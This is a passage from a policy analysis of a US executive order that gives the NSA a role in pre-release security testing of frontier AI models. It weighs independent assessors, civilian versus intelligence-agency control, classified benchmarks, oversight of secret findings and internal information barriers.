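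The proposal names four candidates: a MITRE centre for national security engineering, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon.

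That last advantage is also the plan's main weakness as an information barrier. The centres are independent of AI developers but not of the national security agencies, and the NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. Its researchers could tell the NSA that a test was badly designed, but a developer worried about intelligence collection would have little reason to prefer them to the NSA's own staff. The plan would work better if the Commerce Department chose the centres and the contract barred them from giving a developer's information to their other sponsors.

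### Keeping the government out of pre-release review

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to what he calls a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A developer that depends on officials' goodwill may feel unable to refuse a voluntary review. The review would then work like a licence without the usual published rules and appeals. Nolan's source partly supports this criticism, saying that the framework applies to "state-of-the-art" models that pose a "national-security risk" but does not clearly define either term.

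David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation whoever oversees it, according to Hindustan Times. Moving the tests from the NSA to the Commerce Department would not address that concern for critics like him. Some people in the intelligence community disagreed and wanted testing to be mandatory, according to the Post.

The order expressly rules out licences, as the administration can reply, but in June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under export controls, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These cases support Thierer's worry about informal power. Ending pre-release review would not remove that power, since the government did not need a formal review to restrict Fable.

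Ending government review would be the surest way to stop an agency from misusing an evaluator's access, because government evaluators would have none. But the NSA could still buy models, and private testers would usually not know what foreign hackers can already do. Officials would also depend more on companies to tell them about a dangerous capability before release.

### Does cyber testing need classified knowledge?

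Some testing needs classified intelligence, because testers have to know what foreign hackers can already do. Secrecy also protects the test. Hickok criticises the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

Even so, the public evidence of Mythos's hacking ability came largely from outside the classified world. Anthropic tested the model, Mozilla fixed flaws the model had found in Firefox, and UK AISI tried it in hacking exercises and simulated attacks. Such work can show how well a model hacks, but classified knowledge is more important for deciding whether that skill would give a particular adversary anything new.

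An intelligence agency doesn't have to run the tests that require classified information. In 2024 President Biden assigned tests of nuclear risk to the Energy Department, a civilian department whose laboratories design nuclear weapons. CAISI's agreements already allow classified tests with specialists from other agencies. The Post reports that CAISI has hired AI experts with advanced degrees and built what insiders call a robust evaluation system. It also reports that some in the Commerce Department think this makes CAISI better suited to the job.

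The NSA's practical advantage is harder to argue against. It already has cleared hackers and secure computers, whereas CAISI has about $10 million a year. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, warn that government hiring and security clearances move "at the speed of bureaucracy". Testers with 30 days to examine a model cannot wait for either. This supports borrowing the NSA's staff and facilities for now, but Congress could remove much of the need by giving CAISI more money. An earlier proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, called for a larger version of CAISI, still within NIST, with its own advanced platforms for testing dangerous capabilities.

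### Can one agency attack and defend?

A presidential panel considered this question in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures. The Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies had five members, including Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA. Its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, advised President Obama to make the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which protected government communications, a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also advised him to appoint different people to lead the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

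The group saw a conflict of interest, because people who have found a way into a system may not want anyone to patch it. It also thought that offensive work drew managers' attention more easily than defence, because a successful break-in produces new intelligence while good defence produces few dramatic successes. Outside experts had told the group they doubted the NSA's commitment to defence, and the group hoped a separate agency would rebuild trust.

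The best argument for keeping the two sides together is that each learns from the other. Someone who breaks into networks knows which defences fail. The group agreed, but said the two sides could and should collaborate from separate agencies.

Obama kept one person in charge of both the NSA and Cyber Command. In 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, did the opposite of what the group had advised on defence and merged the Information Assurance Directorate with the signals intelligence directorate in a new Directorate of Operations. He thought the separation between them hindered the agency's work. The NSA partly reversed the merger in 2019 by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate, where it started its AI Security Center in 2023.

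The agency's record partly supports both sides. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and Microsoft publicly credited it. But former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue, the Windows exploit later used in the WannaCry attack, for more than five years. The NSA had also given NIST the random-number algorithm with the possible back door. The EternalBlue and algorithm cases both began before the 2016 merger, when attack and defence had separate directorates under one director. Separate directorates were not enough, which supports the group's case for a separate agency. The evidence is limited, though, because the public rarely hears about the flaws that the NSA keeps secret.

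The same mixture of roles now affects AI. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, reports that in 2026 he set up a joint task force to put commercial AI models on their most secret networks. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and most of its technical expertise comes from the AI Security Center, the office that Biden had told to develop classified cyber tests. Just Security cites reporting from June that suggested Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy Mythos for offensive operations. If that is accurate, Anthropic knew about the use, so it was not a diversion of test access. But an office that helps the military adopt powerful models has a reason to want early access to the next one, even if its testers are honest.

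### Can anyone check secret findings?

Hickok points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role, and prevents researchers from getting the results through freedom of information requests. Supporters of the NSA's role can answer that the congressional intelligence committees can question its officials in private. Committee members could check whether the agency followed its procedures, but they would struggle to notice a technical mistake in a benchmark.

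The Data Encryption Standard shows how long outsiders may have to wait to learn how an intelligence agency influenced a standard. NIST's predecessor adopted it in the 1970s. IBM had designed it with help from the NSA, and neither explained how they had chosen some of its tables, so critics suspected a back door. Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new kind of attack and found that the tables resisted it well. IBM's designers had already known about the attack but kept quiet after talks with the NSA. The agency had also persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, and by 1998 a purpose-built machine could find a key in less than three days.

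The NSA's secret knowledge therefore strengthened the standard's tables, but its advice weakened the standard by shortening the key. Outsiders could criticise the short key at once because they could see it, but they needed more than a decade to clear the tables of suspicion. Outsiders can't see the threshold or the tests in the AI benchmark.

Civilian control doesn't guarantee openness either. CAISI was still part of the Commerce Department when officials told it to stop publishing. But because CAISI had published before, people outside government could see that it had stopped, and Congress began asking why. Outsiders couldn't have noticed a similar change in a classified programme. Analysts doubted that findings would still be shared if security agencies gained more control, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times.

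Outsiders with security clearances could check the tests without making them public. The research-centre plan would help, despite its weakness as a barrier, because its assessors could tell the NSA if a threshold made no sense. Theo Bearman, an IAPS researcher, also wants the government to let qualified outside evaluators test the models. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Independent testers with no ties to the NSA would do more to reassure developers, but they would probably need clearances to examine the classified benchmark.

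### Can developers believe in a barrier inside one agency?

The NSA already has internal rules on who may search which data, but its analysts broke one of them for years. From 2011 the agency barred analysts from using Americans' names or other identifiers to search certain intercepted internet traffic. In October 2016 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, that analysts had broken this rule much more often than it had disclosed. The court criticised the NSA for a lack of candour, and in 2017 the agency stopped part of the collection.

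Supporters of the NSA can fairly say that the system eventually worked, since the agency found the problem and changed its practice. But the agency had records of the searches and had to answer to a court. Under the June order, no court would supervise a similar barrier between the NSA staff who test AI models and those who break into networks. The framework reportedly requires detailed access logs, but they would be a weak check if only the NSA could read them.

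Some proposals from supporters of testing would make the barrier harder to draw. Bearman wants evaluators to have the full 30 days with a model and the government to use it for defence during the same period. That could protect hospitals or military networks sooner. But two groups would then have a legitimate reason to run the model at the same time, so an auditor who saw an unexpected query could not assume that anything was wrong.

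A barrier between two agencies is more credible than one inside a single agency. For the NSA to get CAISI's files, one official must ask and another must agree, and either can refuse or leave a record. Inside one agency, an informal conversation may be enough to pass on the information. But a common superior can weaken a barrier between agencies. As Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton already had a legal basis for requesting some of CAISI's findings. Since October he has also led broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

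The NSA has so far done little in public to separate its roles as tester and customer. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) describes the agency's talks with developers both as a way to carry out the voluntary testing programme and as part of an effort to acquire AI faster. The NSA could assign the two jobs to different officials and bar the testers from negotiating purchases. A developer could then see whether the person arranging the test was also trying to buy its model, though this wouldn't prove that the model was safe from misuse.
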